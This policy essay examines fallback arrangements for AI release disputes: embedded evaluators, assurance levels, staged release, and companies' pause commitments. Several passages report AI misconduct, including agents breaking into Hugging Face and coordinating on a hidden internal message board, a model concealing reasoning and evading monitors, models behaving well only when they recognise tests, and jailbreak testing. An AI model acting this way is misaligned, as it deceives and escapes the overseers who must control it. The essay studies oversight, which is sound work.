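In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving evaluators desks in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR on 15 October, and OpenAI named its four assessors a month later. The terms vary between evaluators, even at the same company. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

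| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | No restriction reported | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
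| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; facts learned from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better than they were in the spring, when the company could have vetoed the whole review, although it did not and made no redactions. They are also better than the terms of Anthropic's other evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical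 and biological weapons. An evaluator called in to settle a dispute about biological weapons would need better terms than SecureBio has.

Requiring OpenAI's confirmation of what its staff tell Apollo could suppress an important finding. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a test was cut short to meet a launch date. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo is not allowed to publish it. However, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm information and explain how this limits its conclusions. A careful reader would notice such a disclosure, but it would not reveal what the engineer had said.

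OpenAI's other assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests pick up behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

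Thezvi praises the choice of assessors but concludes that their terms do not give them the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams.

Neither company is reported to have promised to hold back a model if an embedded evaluator objects, so these arrangements are still advisory. But they could make a binding evaluation much quicker. A team that already has security clearance, working computers and months of familiarity with a model might answer an agreed question in two weeks, while a newcomer could easily spend that long getting access. However, people who share an office for months may become reluctant to embarrass each other. The parties could reduce that risk by periodically replacing some of the team.

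### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels as a common scale for how far people can rely on an audit of an AI company. At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they get deeper access and depend less on the company's word. At level 4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

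By this standard, METR's 2025 review looks closest to level 1, because it lasted ten weeks and relied on many answers METR could not verify. METR's new position at Anthropic probably deserves a higher rating, but Anthropic still chooses what to keep off limits.

The scale rates the audit, not the system, so a level 4 audit might find with great confidence that a model is dangerous. In a fallback, the parties would mainly use the scale to specify beforehand how thorough the evaluation must be. A low-level audit may be enough if both sides trust the developer's data and disagree only about how to interpret them. If the objectors suspect the developer is concealing something, a low-level audit can't settle the dispute, because it would depend on the developer's word.

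### Objections to relying on an evaluator

Critics often object that the company pays the evaluator. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it accepts access and tokens (credit for running the companies' models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company could still punish a harsh verdict by withdrawing access. A company that picks its own evaluators can also decline to invite back one that caused trouble. A fallback can address both problems by setting the list of evaluators, the fee and the access before anyone knows the result, preferably for several releases at a time.

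The shortage of qualified people is harder to get round. METR is working inside both companies, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review. METR did not investigate whether automation of AI research would come before dangerous automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

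Outside evaluators can run out of time to examine the evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Asking narrower questions and training more evaluators would help. For now, sending every disagreement to an outside team would soon create a backlog.

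Tests can also miss rare dangers. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred clean trials rule out only rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million. A widely used model handles many more requests than that, so even a one-in-a-million failure would occur often. Evaluators can learn more from a limited number of trials if they test the safeguards directly. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic check its monitors against models deliberately trained to misbehave. This shows whether the monitors would catch a known kind of failure without waiting for one to occur, but it offers much less protection against kinds that nobody has imagined.

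A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. METR raised this possibility in its 2025 review, and in March 2026 it was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. In the earlier example, a clean result lowered the more worried reviewer's estimate from 30% to about 18%, because a dangerous model would pass only half the time. If a dangerous model recognised the test four times in five and always behaved well when it did, it would pass 90% of the time, and the estimate would fall only to about 28%.

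Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether any model has tried to do so during internal use, and how models behave under strong tests. A model that behaves well in tests may still leave signs of subversion in training records or in logs of ordinary work. But an evaluator needs deep access to find these signs, and logs from a short period of use may not contain enough evidence.

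The parties have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because no evaluator can settle that for them. METR called the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", which leaves open whether anyone should release the model. If the parties adopted the 1% limit from the worked example, an evaluator would only have to judge whether the chance of danger was above or below it. If they cannot agree on a limit, even an excellent evaluation will not end the dispute, and they would do better to negotiate over how many people get the system first and on what conditions.

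## Staged release as the fallback

A staged release gives a system to successively larger groups, or makes its capabilities available a few at a time, with a decision between stages about whether to continue. The parties can still disagree about how dangerous the system is, as long as they agree that the next stage is small enough to risk and agree to act on what happens during it.

### The stages and the way back

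| Stage | Who can use the system | Can the developer go back? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | A test team, on machines cut off from other networks | Yes, unless the system escapes or someone steals it |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Yes, but the code and data it produced remain |
| Selected outside testers | Organisations that the developer or a government has chosen | Yes, at little cost |
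| General access with some capabilities withheld | Any customer, for most tasks | Yes, at a growing cost to customers who rely on it |
| Full access | Any customer, for all permitted tasks | Yes, at a similar cost, but users keep any exploits or designs they have obtained |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | No |

A developer can withdraw a model even after a general release. Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 model in June 2026 after a government order and restored it on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. But developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anyone can then retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

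In the best-known early staged release, in 2019, OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that the larger versions would flood the internet with plausible misinformation. It released the larger versions over the following months. Because OpenAI published the weights each time, it could have slowed later releases but could not have withdrawn earlier ones. The fear turned out to be overblown, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

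The parties also need to define where one stage ends and the next begins. Anthropic gave a few outside customers access to its Mythos model through a "limited research access program" before announcing it. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this might have counted as a public deployment, in which case Anthropic's policy would have required it to publish a discussion of the risks immediately. The policy would have avoided this dispute if it had defined public deployment as, say, access for anyone outside the company.

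### When a stage can settle a dispute

A first stage that goes well is good evidence of safety only if the harm in dispute would appear at small scale, somebody would notice it in time, and the developer could stop it by withdrawing access.

In the worked example, the value of a staged release to the evaluator depends heavily on how often the developer notices a danger during the first stage. The evaluator valued staging at −22 when the developer noticed 70% of the time. The evaluator would prefer staging to holding the system back only if the developer noticed at least 78% of the time, and to an independent evaluation only above 85%. If the developer never noticed, staging would be worth −210, slightly worse than the −200 from releasing the system to everyone at once, because it would delay the benefits without preventing any harm.

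| Harm | Would it appear at small scale? | Would anyone notice in time? | Would withdrawing access stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by rare actors | Probably not | Sometimes | Yes, apart from what they have already obtained |
| Slow-building harm | Yes, but late | Only if the stage is long enough | Partly |
| Theft of weights | No, since one theft is the whole harm | Perhaps not | No |
| Misbehaviour during internal use | Often | Not reliably | Yes, unless the model has copied itself elsewhere |

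Staged release is poorly suited to disputes about misuse by rare actors. If one user in 100,000 has both the wish and the skill to cause a catastrophe, a first stage of 1,000 randomly chosen users would include no such person about 99% of the time, and a stage of 100,000 would include none about 37% of the time. Vetting users makes the stage safer but even less informative, because it excludes the people whose behaviour is in dispute.

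Hired attackers can partly stand in for real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra with access that showed them which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. But OpenAI could have gathered this test evidence without releasing the model to anyone. Attackers can also steal vetted users' accounts, a danger that OpenAI includes in its planning.

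A staged release can expand faster than evidence of slow-building harm appears. For example, a model's users might gradually stop checking its work, so that serious mistakes begin to get through after six weeks. If the developer starts with 1,000 users and increases the number tenfold every two weeks, it will have a million users by the time the first group shows the problem. A stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, and no company is likely to wait that long for harms that take years.

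Theft of weights meets none of the three conditions. Thieves can steal the weights before any release, and the developer cannot withdraw their access afterward. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and tightened access to them. People who disagree about the risk of theft would do better to negotiate over measures like these than over the number of customers.

Staging is best suited to catching misbehaviour during internal use, since a misaligned model may well misbehave in front of a few hundred employees before it has millions of customers. But the employees have to notice. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. The agents had also set up a message board inside OpenAI's network and used it to work together without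 the staff's knowledge. A few days could be too long if a model can copy its own weights out of the company, a danger Anthropic considered in its risk report on Mythos Preview.

OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring. But it found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to. In ordinary alignment tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. Even so, an internal stage without incidents is weaker evidence of safety when the model is better at hiding misbehavior.

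### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

On 25 June 2026, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

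The government and OpenAI both wanted to know whether the safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI also wanted to know whether they got in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that Sol, the most powerful version, had found bugs in two web browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below its Critical threshold. It added that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing Sol in phases.

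It is still unclear who decided to expand access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source then told Axios that the government had given a "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and late the same night OpenAI announced that the model would launch on 9 July. A White House official denied that any permission was needed or given and said such decisions "rest entirely with the companies". That may be formally right, but OpenAI had disliked the limits from the start and kept them until the officials were satisfied, so the government seems to have had something close to a veto.

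OpenAI said the government supported a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns, but nobody published what would count as a concern. TechCentral reported that OpenAI did not name the partners, and De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The framework meant to govern later releases was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

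OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent, arguing that this kind of government control over access keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". His objection is a good one, because officials who choose 20 companies privately can reward friends or punish critics without anyone being able to check. A written rule naming the selectors and their criteria would address much of this problem. OpenAI's complaint about withholding tools is weaker in this case, since the preview lasted only 13 days.

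Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the changes came from the partners' experience or from the government's tests, which could have gone ahead without any customers.

The 20 companies in the preview would also probably never have seen the model's most alarming behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, during an internal test with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI believes that the safeguards its customers had at the time would have prevented the break-in. It later built a test with decoy targets to look for this behaviour. Without safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

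No known rule written beforehand called for the limited preview. But unlike most of the pauses of 2026, it resolved a real disagreement between two parties about how widely to release a model, and did so in two weeks. That is encouraging for staged release as a fallback, although one party was a government that could seriously harm the other for refusing.

### Astra's restricted launch

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, after the pause over its cybersecurity capabilities, and limited both who could use it and what they could do with it. The first users were a limited set of business customers, including some in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that paying ChatGPT users would follow "in the coming days", with a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. A small group of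 testers got the advanced functions first, and members of Daybreak Blue, a more permissive tier, were to get them later.

On tasks that require a working demonstration of an exploit, Astra completed 2.4% with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Since the underlying capability is the same, someone who got past the ordinary safeguards could in effect skip a stage of the release. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves filters and account checks to catch the rest. Withholding a capability of a released model is therefore weaker protection than withholding the whole model from everyone outside the company.

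OpenAI mainly wanted to learn how to loosen the safeguards without helping attackers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately intended, and acknowledged that they would block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI alone appears to decide when to expand access. For the public launch, its leadership relied on an internal Safeguards Report, of which OpenAI published only a summary.

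OpenAI has promised to expand access as its safeguards become more precise and its checks on users become stronger, but it has given no date or measurable standard. It could admit a thousand more organisations tomorrow, or none for a year, without breaking any rule it has published. Outsiders could check a more specific commitment, such as a hypothetical one to admit 500 more organisations after 60 days if the safeguards had wrongly blocked fewer than one in 100 legitimate tasks and nobody had used a stolen account to build an exploit.

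The two launches also had opposite defaults. Access to GPT-5.6 was to expand unless somebody raised a concern, whereas Astra's advanced functions stay restricted until OpenAI decides otherwise. If the parties to a dispute don't specify a default, they will probably have the same argument again at the end of the first stage, when customers are impatient. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's staggered launch frustrated users within days, and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. A party worried about safety should ask for access to stay restricted by default, and a developer that agrees should ask for a deadline for deciding whether to expand it.

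### Whether staging is a commercial launch under another name

Companies in many industries launch products in stages for reasons unrelated to safety, and critics suspect AI companies of presenting the same practice as caution. There is some evidence for this. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Astra's limited release would also give the company time to add computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". Withholding a model as too dangerous for the public is also good advertising, because it makes the model sound impressive and scarce. In April 2026, Anthropic publicised the dangers of Mythos Preview and kept most people from using it, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2.

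Staged release also favours the companies that get access first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Daybreak's partners include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which use OpenAI's models to protect their own customers. A small security firm that competes with CrowdStrike could lose business because it doesn't have the same access.

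The best reply is that early access lets defenders prepare, which also protects people who aren't on the list. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If Apple fixes one of them, everyone who installs the update is safer. Developers therefore have a reason to give early access to large companies that maintain widely used software. Anthropic also offered $100 million in credits to help organisations examine their software, and OpenAI now offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, though free use of a product is also a common way to win customers.

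The reply is convincing for Mythos, which had months between its first limited release and general access to a comparable model. It is less convincing for a 13-day preview, because patches take time to reach users and many organisations would still be exposed after two weeks.

A limited launch can serve both safety and sales, so a commercial motive doesn't prove that the caution is fake. The company's reason for ending the stage is better evidence. If it expands access as soon as it has enough computing capacity, the stage was probably commercial. If it has spare capacity but still waits for a safety result it named beforehand, the stage is at least partly for safety. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart unless the company publishes its criteria for expanding access.

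### Keeping a model inside the company

In November, staff debated keeping future models for internal use only, which may seem like a natural compromise between releasing a model and deleting it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

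The spokesperson is right about theft and misalignment. An internal stage can have weaker protections than a public one. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). When Anthropic described its heavily used Model 2 in August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also admitted it was less confident in its view of the model's abilities, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

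But the remark would be a bad argument for releasing a model. If the dispute is about whether customers could use the model to build a biological weapon, limiting the model to internal use may give the objectors most of what they want.

If the dispute is about misalignment, the stages have to begin inside the company. OpenAI did this with Astra. Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent. OpenAI drew on what it learned from this when it later monitored customers' use.

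Limiting a model to internal use also leaves outsiders without the kind of public-use record that METR relied on when it reviewed Opus 4.6. Parties who settle on internal use should therefore specify which staff may use the model and for what work, and which outsiders may read the logs.

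## What makes a fallback credible

A fallback is credible if the parties have reason to expect that someone will carry it out when its trigger occurs. A developer may agree to pause, to accept an evaluator's answer or to keep a model inside the company, and then break the agreement when a dispute arises. Promises to stop are hard to make credible because a company usually makes them before it has the dangerous model, when it has nothing to lose by stopping, and has to keep them once the model is finished, customers are waiting and a rival is a few months behind.

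Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there announces that it will not build dams to protect any houses. But once people have built houses, the dams are worth their cost, so the government builds them. People expect this, so they build the houses. The government can act this way without being dishonest or foolish, and so can an AI developer that sincerely promises to pause and later sincerely concludes that pausing would be a mistake.

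Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argued that people can gain by giving up their freedom to change their minds. A company benefits from being open to lawsuits, for example, because otherwise nobody would rely on its contracts. Schelling also suggested dividing a large promise into small steps, so that nobody gains much by cheating on any one of them.

A purely self-interested developer keeps a promise if

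chance that others notice a breach × cost of a noticed breach > gain from the breach.

In the earlier worked example, a developer that had promised to hold its system back would gain 80 by releasing it. If outsiders noticed half of all breaches, the penalty for a noticed breach would have to exceed 160 to deter a breach. A promise to accept an independent evaluation needs much less support, because skipping the evaluation would gain the developer only about 4. If the system failed the evaluation, the developer's own estimate of the danger would rise to 1.6% and it would value a release at about −58, so it would want to hold the system back anyway. But after a pause that produced no evidence, it would want to release the system as much as before.

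### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pause commitment is probably the best-documented promise of this kind. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. More capable models needed stronger security and protection against misuse. If the company could not meet a level's requirements, it promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay deploying new ones, or both.

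Under the procedure, Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as computing power. If a model set off a warning before the protections were ready, the company would stop training while staff analysed the risk. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the model's weights and executives would consider deleting them.

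Anthropic also anticipated some of the temptations to abandon its pause commitment. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it said it would not use other companies' dangerous language models as an excuse for its own. It allowed for loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response from Anthropic to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy, which the company was adopting unilaterally.

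The policy's weak point was that the board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without needing anyone else's agreement.

According to GovAI, Anthropic widened the exception in its policy concerning rivals in October 2024. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and in May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

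That May the company also narrowed one of the requirements. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required third-level security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic announced that it was applying the third-level protections to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's reason for the change was that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and a few employees who could steal the model added little to it. That may well be sound, but when a company changes a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a convenient one.

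Anthropic removed the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, but now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

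An appendix to the policy sets out what remains of the promise to delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay as needed until it does |
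| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

If two rivals are close behind Anthropic and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. This situation worries people most, and it may also be the most likely. Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong, and it acknowledges that it will often have too little information to tell.

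Later versions changed the tone more than the obligation. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Under the current wording, it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the appendix does not cover, but nobody can check whether it has done so.

In July, Anthropic clarified when a model counts as highly capable, a definition on which the first two commitments depend. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which it has found hard to define. A company that writes, interprets and revises its own threshold can avoid triggering its commitments without breaking any rule.

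### The argument over dropping it

Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0 after joining Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he defended the change as his personal view. Some of his premises are more convincing than others.

Anthropic argues that a pause by a single company would not make the world safer, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped alone and raised the alarm would look deluded in the present political climate, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Critics reply that a costly pause is one of the few warnings outsiders would believe. GovAI thinks such a pause could have spurred action on the collective problem. The pauses of 2026 slightly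 support the critics, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work and remained among the leading developers. But those pauses lasted weeks, and Karnofsky was worried about one that might last years.

The fear of a pause lasting years rests on the premise that the higher safeguards were unattainable. The old policy implied that future models would need protection against theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that level of capability within two years. In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Critics answer that the company made the promise for exactly this situation. They are right that the premise shows only that keeping the promise would be burdensome. Karnofsky's case for breaking it also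 depends on the premise that a pause would do little good.

Karnofsky's argument about incentives is harder to dismiss. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold could stop a company's work for years, the people making that finding have a strong reason to avoid it, and the evidence is often weak enough to let them. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Another remedy was to let someone who would not bear the consequences make the finding, but Version 3.0 left it with Anthropic.

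The two sides also disagree about whether there was ever a binding promise. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, that a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals, and that the first version should not have given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Some critics recall Anthropic employees telling them that the policy would keep the company from backing out later. Thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. The 2023 text partly supports each side. It plainly allowed amendments, but it also rejected the argument from competitors' behaviour that version 3.0 relies on.

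Finally, Karnofsky argues that ambitious but achievable goals reduce risk more than rigid ones. The main evidence is Anthropic's work on the classifiers that stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made them so robust without something like the old policy. That is good evidence that written requirements can change what a company does. But the classifiers were a condition of deployment when Anthropic built them, and meeting the new goals is not. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention, but it is too early to conclude much from either.

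GovAI disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively, particularly because it thought the Roadmap and the Risk Reports added significant value. It also preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, and it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If that doubt was right, the old promise to pause was not very credible even before February, and removing it reduced safety less than it seemed to.

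A company can reasonably refuse to promise an open-ended pause and still promise, as a fallback, to hold a single disputed model for 45 days. The argument against an open-ended pause applies only weakly to this shorter hold, because it does not require security that nobody has invented and does not let a careless rival take over the industry.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

Anthropic was not alone in making its safeguards depend on its competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did so, explicitly or implicitly, as of October 2025. The frameworks differ in how much a company has to show before it can make an exception to its safeguards.

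| Policy | What the rival has done | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Developed AI so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and explain publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Passed a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
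| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards | Confirm the facts rigorously, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Made a similarly capable model public with weaker security | Adjust its security level | None specified |

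OpenAI's clause is the most careful of the four, but it depends on judgements that are very hard to make. According to Williams and colleagues, the company must establish that the rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not add meaningfully to the total risk. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic, for example, deployed Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. A company knows much less about a rival's model, and it has a commercial reason to think badly of the rival's safeguards.

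The third judgement can be wrong even if the first two are correct. A terrorist may not know that a more dangerous model exists, may find it difficult to use, or may do more harm by combining two models. Accidents such as harmful medical advice increase as more people use an unprotected system. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

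Williams and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can compound. If six developers act in turn and each accepts 10% more risk than the last, the sixth accepts 77% more than the starting level. The researchers find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

These clauses seriously weaken a fallback because they release the company from its promise when rivals are putting the most pressure on it. But removing them might make companies unwilling to promise anything. A compromise would be to let a company suspend a fallback only after an outside body has confirmed what the rival did, and only for the kind of harm the rival's release has already made likely.

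### A body that can block a release

A promise is easier to believe if the people who would gain by breaking it cannot do so alone. The clearest example inside a company is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of its nonprofit parent. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. These commitments are harder to reverse than an ordinary policy because OpenAI would have to answer to two state officials.

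It is less clear how the committee would use the power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release. Formal authority can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. A committee that blocked a valuable launch might face a similar revolt.

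Anthropic's trustees have less direct power over releases, since Anthropic needs their approval only when its case rests heavily on marginal risk. The board has to consult them when it changes the policy but doesn't need their approval, so they could not have kept the pause commitment by voting against its removal. They can elect directors, which gives them influence over time but is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent.

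A body that can block releases can do nothing about one it doesn't know about. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint board with OpenAI that was supposed to approve such uses. The test was small and caused no known disaster, but the public did not learn that Microsoft had bypassed the board until June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

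Technical controls could make it harder for executives to override a fallback. Anthropic planned in 2024 to require more than one person's authorisation for access to model weights. A company could apply the same idea to releases, so that nobody could give customers access to a disputed model without a code held by the safety committee. Executives could eventually replace the system, but they would have to do it deliberately, and their engineers would know.

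### Staff who can raise the alarm

Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken a rule. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive the reports is independent of the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer's conduct, a board member must receive it. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person who reported from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. Anthropic says a revision announced in March 2026 added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

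These are good protections, but they mainly cover breaches of the policy. Since the policy no longer contains a general promise to pause, an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous has no breach to report. Fewer employees may also see the full evidence. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance, but since July it has promised to share them with at least 200 people. The company cites the sensitivity of the material and its own growth.

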